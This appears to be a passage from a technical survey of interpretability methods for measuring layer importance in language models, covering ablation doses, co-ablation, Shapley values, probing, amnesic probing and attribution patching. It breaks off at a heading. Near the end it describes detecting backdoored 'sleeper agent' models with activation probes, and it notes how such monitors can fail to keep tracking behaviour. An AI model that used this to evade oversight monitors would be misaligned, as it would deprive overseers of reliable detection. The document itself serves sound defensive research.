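To tell the two apart, *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) varied the size of the intervention. It asked four language models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In every model, the paper found a "core" of one or two neurons that carried a little over half of the margin between the two verdicts.

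Suppose a core neuron has activation a on a statement, and m is the midpoint between a and its activation on the partner statement. An experimenter who sets the neuron to some value c then gives it a dose of

λ = (c − m) / (a − m)

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged. A dose of 0 removes the difference in its value between the true and false statements, and a dose of −1 gives it the value it has on the partner statement.

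Every ordinary ablation of the neuron also applies a dose, but the experimenter hasn't chosen it. If the activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, the midpoint is 2. Setting the neuron to zero then gives a dose of −2 on the true statement, well past a full reversal, and +2 on the false statement, which amplifies the neuron's usual signal instead of removing it. Replacing the activation with its average over a balanced dataset gives a dose of 0 on average, but for one pair of statements the dose reached a magnitude of 5.1. Resampling gives a dose near 1 or −1, depending on which kind of statement the replacement comes from.

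Ahmad and colleagues then measured what a later component contributed at each dose. They swapped its activation for the one it would have on the partner statement, with the core dosed there too, and recorded how much the margin fell. They found that this contribution, E, roughly follows a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the component contributes when the core carries no true-or-false signal, and γ is how strongly the component responds to that signal. Ahmad and colleagues call the component a counterweight if γ is negative, because it works against the core, and a relay if γ is positive, because it passes the core's signal on.

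In the three-block example, block 3 compensates for changes to block 2. With s = +1, a dose of λ makes block 2 add 2λ to d, and block 3 then adds 1.5(1 − λ).

| Dose to block 2 | Block 2 adds | Block 3 adds | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary run) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| 0 (same as skipping) | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| −1 (full reversal) | −2 | 3 | 1 |

Block 3 never switches on. It always adds 1.5u and subtracts 0.75d, and in the ordinary run these cancel. Skipping block 2 removes the amount that block 3 was subtracting. (Swapping in block 3's output from the other input, as Ahmad and colleagues do, would give E = 3 − 3λ, because that output has the opposite sign.)

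Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 directions in the four language models. A direction is a fixed vector that a small component, usually one neuron, adds to the stream in varying amounts. They fitted the line for each direction at doses of 1, 0 and −1, and 68 of the 81 lines had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these 68 directions, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. At doses of 0.5 and −0.5, which were not used for fitting, the lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variation, depending on the model.

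In Gemma-2-9B, for example, a neuron that promotes the word "wrong" lowered the margin on true statements by 1.42 in the ordinary run, so it was already opposing the correct verdict. After a full reversal of the core, it raised the margin by 0.47. An experimenter who looked only at the effect after the reversal would call the neuron a backup.

Other evidence suggests that the opposition is built in. The more closely a direction's input weights matched what the core writes to the stream, the larger the magnitude of γ tended to be (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82), and this comparison requires no ablation. But the match can't be used to tell whether γ is positive or negative, and it correlated about as strongly with the directions' ordinary contributions as with γ. Ahmad and colleagues also tested GPT-2 small on supplying the right name. Of the ten heads that the intervention could reach,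 seven followed the line. All seven were counterweights, including five that earlier researchers had labelled as backups.

The results give good reason to doubt that compensation requires a special repair mechanism, but they cover much less than "every ablation". Ahmad and colleagues mainly studied one true-or-false task and took their readings at a single token. They chose directions whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "wrong", so the ratio of counterweights to relays may not be typical. Their results for single neurons also may not apply to whole layers.

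The straight line is also only an approximation, and a curve with a quadratic term better predicted the responses to the extra doses. Beyond a dose of 1 or −1, where the core's activation leaves its natural range, most responses level off. Many real ablations fall outside that range. When Ahmad and colleagues replaced one of GPT-2's core heads with its average, 40% of the pairs received a dose beyond 1 or −1. They accept that some components elsewhere might really be dormant until an ablation activates them.

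Skipping a layer understates its contribution whether a later layer compensates by switching on or by no longer counteracting it. The dispute over which happens therefore matters less for ranking layers than for finding the ones that compensate. A later layer that normally counteracts the earlier one has detectable effects in the intact network, but one that switches on only after the removal may not.

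### Removing layers together

An obvious remedy is to remove the suspected backup as well. In the three-block example, skipping blocks 2 and 3 together lowers D by 2, which is 1.5 more than the total drop from skipping each one separately. The extra 1.5 is their interaction, and it shows that each block matters more when the other is missing.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from GPT-2 small. Removing the three heads that normally copy the correct name changed the margin by only 0.28 out of 2.57. Earlier work had identified eight backups for these heads. Removing all eleven heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

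Testing every combination is rarely possible, so Gong and colleagues start from a set of components already known to matter. They measure how much each remaining component's effect grows once that set is gone:

growth = effect of removing the candidate after the set − effect of removing it from the intact network

With block 2 as the known set, block 3's effect on D grows from 0 to 1.5. An imaginary fourth block that always adds zero would look the same as block 3 in the intact network, where neither adds anything and skipping either changes nothing. But the fourth block's effect would stay at zero when block 2 is missing. Gong and colleagues prove more generally that measurements of single components in an intact network can be identical for a dormant backup and an irrelevant part.

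In GPT-2 small, growth ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method tried on the intact network and 50% for chance. Removing other sets of three heads did similar damage but didn't expose the same backups, so the growth wasn't just a reaction to any disturbance. When the original three heads were removed and the heads identified by growth were frozen at their ordinary outputs, the margin fell sharply, which is good evidence that those heads carried the repair.

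The method takes little compute because the number of runs grows linearly with the number of candidates. But someone has to supply the initial set. If two layers can each completely replace the other, removing them one at a time won't identify either as a starting point.

### Shapley values

Joint ablation reveals that blocks 2 and 3 matter together, but not how to divide the 2 points of margin between them. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for this kind of problem in the 1950s, for games in which players earn a payoff together. Here the layers are the players and the payoff is the decision metric. For a network with n layers, layer i receives

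φᵢ = sum over every set S of other layers of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where v(S) is the metric when only the layers in S are running, and |S| is the number of layers in S.

To compute the formula's value for layer i, we start with every layer switched off, switch the layers on one at a time in some order, and record how much the metric rises when layer i is switched on. The value is the average of this rise over all possible orders. Each layer keeps its usual position in the network, whatever the order. The three-block example has six orders, shown here for s = +1.

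| Order of joining | Block 1 adds | Block 2 adds | Block 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The averages are the Shapley values, and they add up to the full margin of 2. The effects of skipping each block alone add up to 2.5, because block 1's effect of 2 already includes everything the other two blocks do with its output. Block 3, which had no effect when skipped alone, has a Shapley value of 0.25.

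The main obstacle is that an exact calculation needs a result for every possible set of layers, so each extra layer doubles the work. Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi (2024), in *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models*, treated the attention part and the MLP of each layer as separate players, which gives Llama 3 8B 64 players and about 18 billion billion possible sets. To make the calculation feasible, they removed at most four parts at a time, and only adjacent ones. By their formula, this leaves 248 sets.

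Zhang and colleagues applied the method to Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, using six datasets of yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. A few early parts, which they call cornerstone layers, dominated. The top three had 29% to 38% of the total Shapley value, depending on the model, and always included the first layer's attention part. They also removed each part on its own and averaged the loss of accuracy.

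| Model | Share of Shapley value, top three parts | Accuracy lost, one cornerstone removed | Accuracy lost, one other part removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29.1% | 29.3% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37.0% | 36.7% | 0.9% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 37.5% | 23.5% | 1.3% |

Removing a cornerstone layer from either Llama model usually reduced its performance to chance, while Mixtral stayed above chance on five of the six datasets. Zhang and colleagues suggest that cornerstone layers do basic processing that all later layers rely on. If so, we can learn little about any particular decision from a layer's high score, for the same reason that we learn little from skipping a model's first layer.

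Zhang and colleagues also suggest that the other layers overlap in what they do, which would explain why removing any one of them has so little effect. Their shortcut is poorly suited to testing this because it removes at most four neighbouring parts at once. In McGrath and colleagues' example, the attention part of layer 20 compensated for that of layer 18, and removing both, along with the parts between them, means removing five. Zhang and colleagues assume that distant layers interact less, and acknowledge that their sampling may bias the scores.

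### What the average means

Removing more layers at once would catch distant backups, but it can also break the network. The exact formula gives every size of set the same total weight, so in a 32-layer model, half of a layer's score comes from networks missing at least 16 of the other 31 layers. Many of those networks would produce nonsense, and adding one layer to them may change nothing or have an erratic effect.

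Rushing and Nanda warn that even one ablation can produce activations that no input would, making the model's behaviour hard to interpret. An exact Shapley value averages over a huge number of ablated networks. It measures what a layer adds to a randomly assembled part of the network, which may be quite different from what it adds to the network people use. Limiting the removals to a few layers reduces this problem, but the score is then close to that of an ordinary ablation and has the same limitations.

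Block 3's score of 0.25 comes entirely from the one order in which it joins after block 1 but before block 2. In the complete network it adds nothing. If its coefficient were 2, it could fully replace block 2, and the two blocks would get equal Shapley values of 0.33, even though block 2 would still be adding 2 to the margin and block 3 would only be a backup, adding nothing.

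## What can be read from a layer and what the network uses

Unlike the methods described so far, which change the network and measure what happens to the decision, probing leaves the network unchanged. A researcher records a layer's activations on many inputs and trains a separate classifier, the probe, to predict some property of the input from those activations. The probe's accuracy on new inputs is the property's decodability at that layer. Concluding that the network makes its decision at the layer where this accuracy peaks requires several further assumptions.

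### Training a probe at each layer

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, used a typical procedure to study how language models represent moral content. The data were 240 pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". For each sentence and layer, Reblitz-Richardson averaged the residual stream over the token positions to get a vector h, then fitted weights w and a constant b so that

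probability that the sentence is morally loaded = 1/(1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

The language model's weights stay fixed. Testing the probe on sentences it wasn't trained on gives one accuracy per layer, which can be plotted as a curve. A simpler probe is not fitted and uses the difference between the average activations of the two classes as w.

The curve shows how easily a simple classifier can read the property at each depth. The network computes every layer's activations from the input, so no layer can hold more information about the property than the input does. A rise in the curve therefore means that the property is becoming easier to read, not that the network has added information about it.

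Probe accuracy often varies little between layers. In OLMo-2 1B, a small language model with published training checkpoints, average accuracy across the 16 layers reached about 95% after 4,000 training steps and stayed there. With so many layers near 100%, which one scores highest is mostly chance. Reblitz-Richardson therefore also measured how much random noise could be added to the activations before accuracy fell below 60%. Late layers seemed to tolerate 7 to 15 times as much noise as early ones, but their activations were also about eight times as large. Scaling the noise to the size of the activations reduced the ratio to about 2.

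### From a peak to a decision

The argument "the property is most decodable at layer L, so the network makes the decision at L" needs four premises:

1. A probe reads the property most accurately at layer L.
2. The network has worked out the property, and the probe only reads off the result.
3. The network works it out at layer L, not earlier.
4. Later layers read the property from the activations at L, and the decision depends on what they read.

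A probing experiment tests only the first.

### When the probe does the work

A flexible enough probe can learn a task from any activations that preserve the input, even if the network has learned nothing about the task. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes using a control task to detect this. In its main example, part-of-speech tagging with 45 possible tags, the control task gives every distinct word a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears, so "cat" might always count as a preposition. The network can't have learned these tags, so a probe can do well only by memorising which word has which tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

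They tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Probe | ELMo layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP | 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear | 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The MLP probe is as accurate as the linear one, but it could have achieved most of that accuracy by memorising words. Probes on layer 1 are slightly more accurate than probes on layer 2 but much less selective, perhaps because they can more easily identify the word the network is processing.

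*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that selectivity rewards probes for being bad at memorising, and recommends more complex probes because simple ones are more likely to miss what a model has learned. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on the random tags drops substantially when the probe reads an untrained model, so this accuracy depends on the activations as well as on the probe. A layer can therefore have low selectivity just because it preserves word identity well. Control tasks seem more useful for warning about a particular probe than for ranking layers.

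The control also has to test for the specific shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that sort activations from a model's written reasoning into successes and failures. Such a probe could score well just by detecting how far into the reasoning an activation occurs, so one control shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes scored higher than this control.

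The obvious shortcut for a probe of moral content is to rely on vocabulary. Reblitz-Richardson wrote 200 further pairs in which the verb stays the same and milder words change the moral meaning, as when someone lies to her parents "to protect" or "to humiliate" her brother. After training on three kinds of sentence, a probe classified a fourth kind with 85% accuracy, compared with 60% for a classifier based only on which words occurred. This is good evidence that the model combines the words, but it doesn't show what the model does with the result.

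### The stream keeps what earlier layers wrote

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a probe at layer 25 may still detect a property that layer 5 added, and probe accuracy could peak anywhere in between.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, tried to find the layer that forms a concept rather than one that carries it along. At each layer, they averaged the probe's score, which is the length of the residual stream's component along the probe's direction, over the positive examples. Among layers where the probe's accuracy was close to its peak, they looked for the largest rise in this average from one layer to the next, and called the result the belief layer. In Gemma-2-2B, it was layer 22 for toxicity and layer 14 for truthfulness.

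Looking for a rise in the score makes more sense than looking for a peak, but Gemma-2-2B registers toxicity before layer 22, since probes could read it from early layers. Most of the signal came from two features (learned directions that each respond to a narrow kind of input) in the first layer, one responding to derogatory language and the other to slurs and expletives. The score can also rise because the residual stream vector gets longer, which is the same scale problem Reblitz-Richardson found with noise.

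Palit and colleagues also removed the features that fed only the toxicity probe. The probe's average score fell from 102.5 to 41.3, but the model's next token never changed. Removing the features that fed only the next token changed that token every time and left the score at 101.8. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where removing the probe's features changed the token in 25% of prompts.

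They conclude that knowing and saying rely on separate mechanisms, but the next token is often not a decision about the concept. In their example, a neutral report quotes an insult and the model continues with "removed". Even if that token stays the same, the model might still use its representation of toxicity when asked whether to block the post.

### Amnesic probing

To find out whether later layers read a property, one can erase it and see what changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with a procedure called iterative nullspace projection:

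1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from a layer's activations.
2. Remove the part of each activation vector that the probe reads. For a probe with a single direction w, this replaces h with h − (h·w / ‖w‖²)w.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until no probe does more than one percentage point better than always guessing the commonest label.

The network then continues from the altered activations. Removing any information might do damage, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. If removing random directions does as much damage, the experiment provides no evidence that the network uses the property.

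They applied the method to BERT, a 12-layer language model whose residual stream has 768 numbers per token. In the first experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict, and its normal accuracy was 94%. They removed each property after the last layer. All figures except the number of directions are percentage accuracies.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy, random removal | Word accuracy, property removed |
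|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76.0 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Probes identified phrase boundaries with accuracy well above the 59% expected from guessing, yet removing this information did no harm. Removing part-of-speech information did a great deal of harm, far more than the random control. Across the six properties, probe accuracy didn't predict how much harm the removal caused, though with only six, only a very strong relationship would be detectable.

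The result for grammatical role is much weaker. Erasing it meant removing 738 of 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random was almost as destructive. When BERT had to predict hidden words instead, accuracy was 4.7% after either removal. By the paper's rule, that experiment gives no evidence that BERT uses grammatical role, although Elazar and colleagues list it among the properties that matter.

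The loss of accuracy also depended on the part of speech. When the words were hidden, removing information about the 12 part-of-speech tags lowered accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. The network predicted content words in place of function words. In the sentences the researchers inspected, it predicted "rotate" instead of "and", "say" instead of "of", and "final" instead of "a".

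The most useful experiment for ranking layers removed the 12 tags from one layer at a time. When the words were visible to BERT, probes read the tags with over 80% accuracy at every layer, but removal did the most damage at layer 11, where performance fell by 41 points. When the words were hidden, removal did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12. Probes read the tags accurately only towards the end of the network in this case, so choosing a layer by probe accuracy would have missed layer 3.

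### Problems with erasing a property

The method removes only what a linear probe can find, and later layers are nonlinear, so they may recover the property from what remains. When Elazar and colleagues removed the 12 tags from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on the layers after it were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. Behaviour may therefore survive a removal because later layers rebuilt the property. Barez and colleagues add that the network may hold a second copy or reach the same answer by another route. Compensation causes the same difficulty for ablation.

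The method can also remove too much. A probe uses anything that correlates with the label, such as a word's position in the sentence, so the erasure removes that too. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the network the correct labels back and retrained the layers after the erasure. Word accuracy returned to near or above its original level for five of the properties in the first experiment, but only to 74% for grammatical role. The check is lenient, because the same labels and training raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points even when nothing had been removed.

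Removing random directions is also a fairly weak control. Activations are usually much larger along some directions than others, and a probe may pick directions along which they are large. Removing the same number of random directions then takes away less of the activation. A stricter control scales the random removal so that both removals take away the same amount.

### Probing the three-block example

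In the three-block example, the number x always equals s, so a linear probe can read s with 100% accuracy at every depth. The accuracy curve is therefore flat and can't be used to rank the blocks.

Training a separate probe on each number shows where copies of s appear. A number that is still 0 on both inputs gives 50% accuracy. The last column shows the probe's score when s = +1. The probe's direction is the difference between the two average states, scaled to length 1.

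| | Accuracy from x | Accuracy from u | Accuracy from d | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100% | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| After block 1 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 1.41 |
| After block 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2.45 |
| After block 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2.45 |

After block 1, a probe would read both x and u with 100% accuracy, but the later blocks, 2 and 3, use only u and d. Setting x to zero at that point leaves D at 2, while setting u to zero reduces D to 0.

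The belief-layer rule picks block 2, where the score rises most. Like Block Influence, it ranks the block that adds the larger number first, whereas skipping blocks ranked block 1 first.

Amnesic probing shows that the decision depends on s, but it can't rank the blocks either. After block 1, the states on the two inputs are (1, 1, 0) and (−1, −1, 0). The probe's direction runs through both, so projecting it out leaves only zeros, and D = 0. The same happens at every other depth. Removing one random direction instead leaves D at 1.33 on average, so the effect passes the random control. But the erasure destroys every copy of s, including the unused one in x. For a single position, it has the same limitation as patching the whole state.

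### Probes and interventions on the same model

Several papers from 2026 each ran both kinds of experiment on a single model. In an appendix, Reblitz-Richardson compared them in OLMo-3 7B, which has layers numbered 0 to 31. In the final model, probes read moral content best at layer 10, while causal tracing gave the largest effect at layer 0.

Reblitz-Richardson calls this comparison exploratory and uncontrolled. Probe accuracy was near 100% at so many layers that the peak moved when the probe's random seed changed, and there was no test of whether the causal effect was specific to moral content. Layer 0 runs before layer 10, so the model can't literally store moral information in the middle layers and use it in early ones, as the appendix suggests. A more likely explanation for the result is that changing a network's first layer affects almost any decision, as skipping it does.

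In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models that handle both text and images. They found the direction that separates average text activations from average image activations, then removed some or all of the stream's component along it while the models worked on text-only tasks. One task was to say whether a list of walking instructions leads back to the start. A control task was to evaluate logical expressions such as "True and False".

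In Chameleon-7B, removing the direction at layer 5 lowered accuracy on the walking task by 27.6 points and raised it on the logic task by 5.6. Over layers 0 to 7, random removals of the same size had no such selective effect. In BAGEL, which has separate paths for understanding and generating images, removing the understanding path's direction had no significant selective effect, and removing 16 directions hurt the control tasks more than the spatial ones (32 points versus 20).

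The probes showed little of this difference. With all the activations available, they were at least 99.9% accurate at identifying which of the two tasks a prompt came from, at every layer of both models. This isn't surprising, because the tasks use different words.

Probes restricted to the one direction seem to do better, with 100% at Chameleon's layer 5 and 73% at BAGEL's layer 27. But random directions also worked well in Chameleon, and the 100% was at most about one standard deviation above them, while BAGEL's 73% was 2.65 standard deviations above. Judging the probes against random directions would therefore have favoured BAGEL, where the intervention failed. However, the interventions weren't equally strong, because Zhang and colleagues removed the whole component in Chameleon and only 30% of it in this BAGEL test.

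Qwen3-VL-8B showed the opposite mismatch. Removing the direction at its layer 8 had a very large and specific effect, but a probe on that direction distinguished the two tasks with only 54% accuracy, compared with an average of 82.5% for probes on random directions.

Zhang and colleagues also trained probes to read whether the path in the walking instructions ends ahead of or behind its start. For the model Emu3, the probe was 90% accurate, yet the model answered only 12% to 18% of the walking questions correctly. They infer that Emu3 has the information but fails to use it. However, in eight of the ten models, including Emu3, this probe worked best at the embedding layer, before any block had run. The probe was probably relying on clues in the wording, so Emu3 may never have computed where the path ends.

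In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar split, but among features within layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct rather than between layers. They told the model to answer deceptively about whether statements were true, and decomposed the layer's activations into 16,384 features. They ranked the features by how closely each matched the direction of a truth probe, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to each, estimated from gradients. Only two features were in the top 16 of both rankings. The table shows how often the answer changed when they removed different parts of the activations.

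| Removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features chosen by their actual contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% |
| 16 features ranked high by both the probe and the gradient | 12.1% |
| 16 features that best match the probe's direction | 6.1% |
| 16 random features | 0.8% |

The features that best matched the probe's direction had half the effect of the shared ones, although removing them took out more than twice as much of the stream. The probe's direction as a whole did affect the answers, and features chosen by their contribution to the probe's score, which takes into account how strongly each one is active, had nearly as much effect. So Tiwari and colleagues have shown that the probe's weights alone are a poor guide to which features matter, which is narrower than the claim in their title. The changes also did not make the model honest. In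 one test with the shared features, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", regardless of which answer was correct.

Sometimes the network uses the information that a probe can read from a layer. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, trained a probe on Llama-3.3-70B that predicted with 87% accuracy which of two kinds of response the model was about to give. Adding the probe's direction to the activations raised one kind from 0% to 86% of responses. Removing the direction more than halved how often that kind occurred naturally, and a random direction of the same size had no effect. These interventions were needed to show that the probe's direction could control the behaviour.

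### Where probes are useful

Probing takes little compute because the network runs only once on each input, and the saved activations are enough to train a probe at every layer. An intervention needs a new run for each layer and input. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest probing for the direction of interest first and intervening where the probe works. In Chameleon-7B, this would have narrowed the search to layers 0 to 15, which is half the network but includes layer 5. In Qwen3-VL-8B, it would have led the search away from the direction that mattered.

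If a linear probe with plenty of training data does no better than guessing, the property probably can't be read linearly from that layer and position. The network might still encode it nonlinearly or at another token. Barez and colleagues therefore warn against concluding from low accuracy that a layer doesn't encode a property.

For monitoring, it may not matter whether the network uses the information a probe reads. Barez and colleagues describe a test on "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears, such as the year 2024 in the prompt. Without using examples of the trigger or the bad behaviour, MacDiarmid and colleagues built a detector from the difference between the model's activations when it answers "yes" and "no" to a question about whether it is doing something dangerous. The detector's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random triggered input above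 a random normal one, was over 99%.

The task may have been unusually easy, because the triggered and normal activations were so far apart that many directions would have separated them. A monitor's reading also has to keep tracking the behaviour, and if the network doesn't use what the probe reads, further training could change the behaviour without changing the reading. The best layer for such a monitor may be a poor place to correct the behaviour.

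## Estimating a layer's effect from gradients and direct contributions

Patching takes a new run for every activation, so researchers who want to compare thousands of components often estimate the effects instead, using quantities they can compute in one or two ordinary runs. Most of these estimates, called attribution scores, come from gradients, and some come from what a component adds directly to the output.

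### Attribution patching

Suppose an experimenter overwrites an activation's corrupted value with its clean one. Let M(a) be the decision metric when the activation has the value a and all later layers recompute. Activation patching finds M(a_clean) − M(a_corrupted) by running the network. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed estimating this difference with a first-order Taylor expansion, which treats M as a straight line near the corrupted value:

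M(a) ≈ M(a_corrupted) + (a − a_corrupted) · ∇M(a_corrupted)

The gradient ∇M lists how fast the metric changes as each number in the activation changes. Setting a to its clean value and rearranging gives

estimated effect = (a_clean − a_corrupted) · ∇M(a_corrupted)

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. To estimate the effect of corrupting a clean run, the experimenter swaps the two values and takes the gradient from the clean run. The gradient covers every route from the activation to the output, so the result estimates the total effect.

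One backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives the gradient for every activation at once. All the estimates therefore take two forward passes and one backward pass, about as much computation as four forward passes. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 forward passes, about 30,000 times as much computation. The gap is even larger for neurons. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

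Attribution patching saves much less computation when scoring whole layers. Scoring the output of each of 48 layers by patching takes 48 runs, which is feasible for most researchers, and Kramár and colleagues concede that their work offers no benefit for whole layers if the prompts are short. Attribution patching is more useful for testing every position of a long prompt separately, or for finding which heads or neurons account for a layer's effect. The estimates for the heads in one layer add up to the estimate for its attention part, but estimates from different layers can't be added because an earlier layer's estimate already includes effects that pass through later ones.

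In the three-block example, let s = −1 be the corrupted input and s = +1 the clean one. Raising u by 1 after block 1 raises D by 2, because block 2 adds 2 more and block 3's two terms cancel. Block 1's output differs by 2 between the runs, so its estimated effect is 2 × 2 = 4. Raising d by 1 after block 2 raises D by 1 directly but makes block 3 add 0.75 less, so the gradient is 0.25. Block 2's output differs by 4, so its estimated effect is 4 × 0.25 = 1. Block 3's output is the same in both runs, so its estimated effect is 0. Patching each block changes D by exactly its estimated effect because the network is linear.

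### Saturation

Real networks are not linear, and the slope at the starting point can be a poor guide to what happens further away. Take the function

f(a) = 1 − max(0, 1 − a)

The function f(a) = min(a, 1) rises with a slope of 1 until a reaches 1, and is flat from there on. Moving a from 2 to 0 lowers f from 1 to 0, so the true effect has a size of 1. The gradient estimate multiplies the slope at the starting point by the change in a. The slope at 2 is zero, so the estimate is 0. This failure is called saturation. Moving a from 0 to 2 instead gives an estimate of 2, twice the true effect. The estimate can therefore miss a component's effect or overstate it, depending on which run supplies the gradient.

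Attention weights are often saturated, meaning so close to 0 or 1 that they barely respond to small changes in their inputs. Kramár and colleagues compared gradient estimates with real patches in Pythia-12B and found that many of the important components the estimates missed were queries and keys, the vectors that determine the attention weights. To fix this, they recompute the attention weights exactly with the patched query or key and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

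Gradient-based estimates can also be zero because the metric is flat at the unaltered run. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, warn against scoring patches by KL divergence, which measures how far the output probabilities have moved from those of the unaltered run. KL divergence is at its minimum, zero, in that run, so its gradient there is zero and every estimate is zero.

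For whole layers, normalisation may be the bigger problem. Transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard size before using it, so changing its length doesn't change what is read from it, and the gradient along the stream's own direction is zero. Suppose the three-block example divided its final state by its length before reading D, and that the corrupted state is (−1, −1, −2) and the clean state is (1, 1, 2). Patching in the clean state moves D from −0.82 to 0.82 and reverses the decision. But the two states lie on the same line through the origin, and the gradient along that line is zero, so the estimated effect is 0.

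In GPT-2 small, Nanda found that the estimates were good for attention heads and for most layers' attention and MLP outputs, but bad for the whole residual stream and for the first MLP. He had expected them to be nearly perfect for the residual stream close to the last layer, but normalisation made them inaccurate there.

### Cancellation

An estimate can also fail because a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. In the three-block example, patching block 2 raises D by 4 directly and makes block 3 subtract 3, so the total effect is 1. If block 3 were nonlinear and the gradient overstated its response by a third, the estimated indirect effect would be −4 and the estimated total would be 0, so block 2 would wrongly appear to have no effect on D.

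Kramár and colleagues found neurons like this in Pythia-12B. Two of the three they singled out as badly underestimated had direct effects about 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects. To catch such neurons, they run the backward pass once per layer, stopping the gradient through that layer each time, and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. Stopping the gradient through block 3 would give block 2 an estimate of 4, so block 2 would no longer look irrelevant.

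This average is better for finding candidate components than for measuring their effects. In the ordinary, linear version of the example, it gives the blocks scores of 3.5, 2.5 and 0, although their effects are 4, 1 and 0. Kramár and colleagues therefore use the estimates to decide which components to patch first. Patching reveals which components the estimates overrated, but a component with a very low estimate may never be patched, so missing a component is a more serious error than overrating one.

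Some errors in gradient estimates are useful. When a later head compensates for an earlier one, patching the earlier head may barely change the output. Nanda points out that a gradient estimate is still likely to identify the earlier head, because the compensation is nonlinear and a linear approximation won't reproduce it exactly.

### Integrated gradients and relevance propagation

Integrated gradients corrects the error caused by saturation by averaging the gradient along the path between the two values. As a moves from 2 to 0 in the example, the slope of f is 0 for half the path and 1 for the other half. Multiplying the average, 0.5, by the difference of −2 gives the correct effect, −1. With enough steps, the method recovers the true effect of changing a single component.

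Each step needs its own forward and backward pass, and these must be repeated for each component if the experimenter follows its path separately. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) estimates that ten steps for every attention head in a model with 8 billion parameters would take about 25 GPU-days per task. Patching a head exactly takes one forward pass, so the approximation no longer saves computation. A compromise that needs less computation is to take one gradient halfway between the two runs. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that this comes closer to the effect of patching the whole state than a gradient taken at the starting point.

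Layer-wise relevance propagation replaces the gradient with coefficients that follow a separate rule for each kind of operation. The rules are designed to keep the total score constant as it passes backwards from layer to layer. The rule for normalisation treats the number that divides the stream as a constant. In the normalised version of the three-block example, that number is 2.45, so the estimate becomes 4/2.45 = 1.63, which equals the change in D.

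For activation functions, the rule uses the ratio of output to input instead of the slope. If we treat f as a single activation function, its ratio at a = 2 is 0.5, which correctly estimates the effect of changing a to 0. But for a change from 2 to 1, the same ratio gives an effect of −0.5, although f doesn't change. Relevance propagation therefore avoids some of the gradient's failures, but its estimates can still be wrong.

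### How accurate the estimates are

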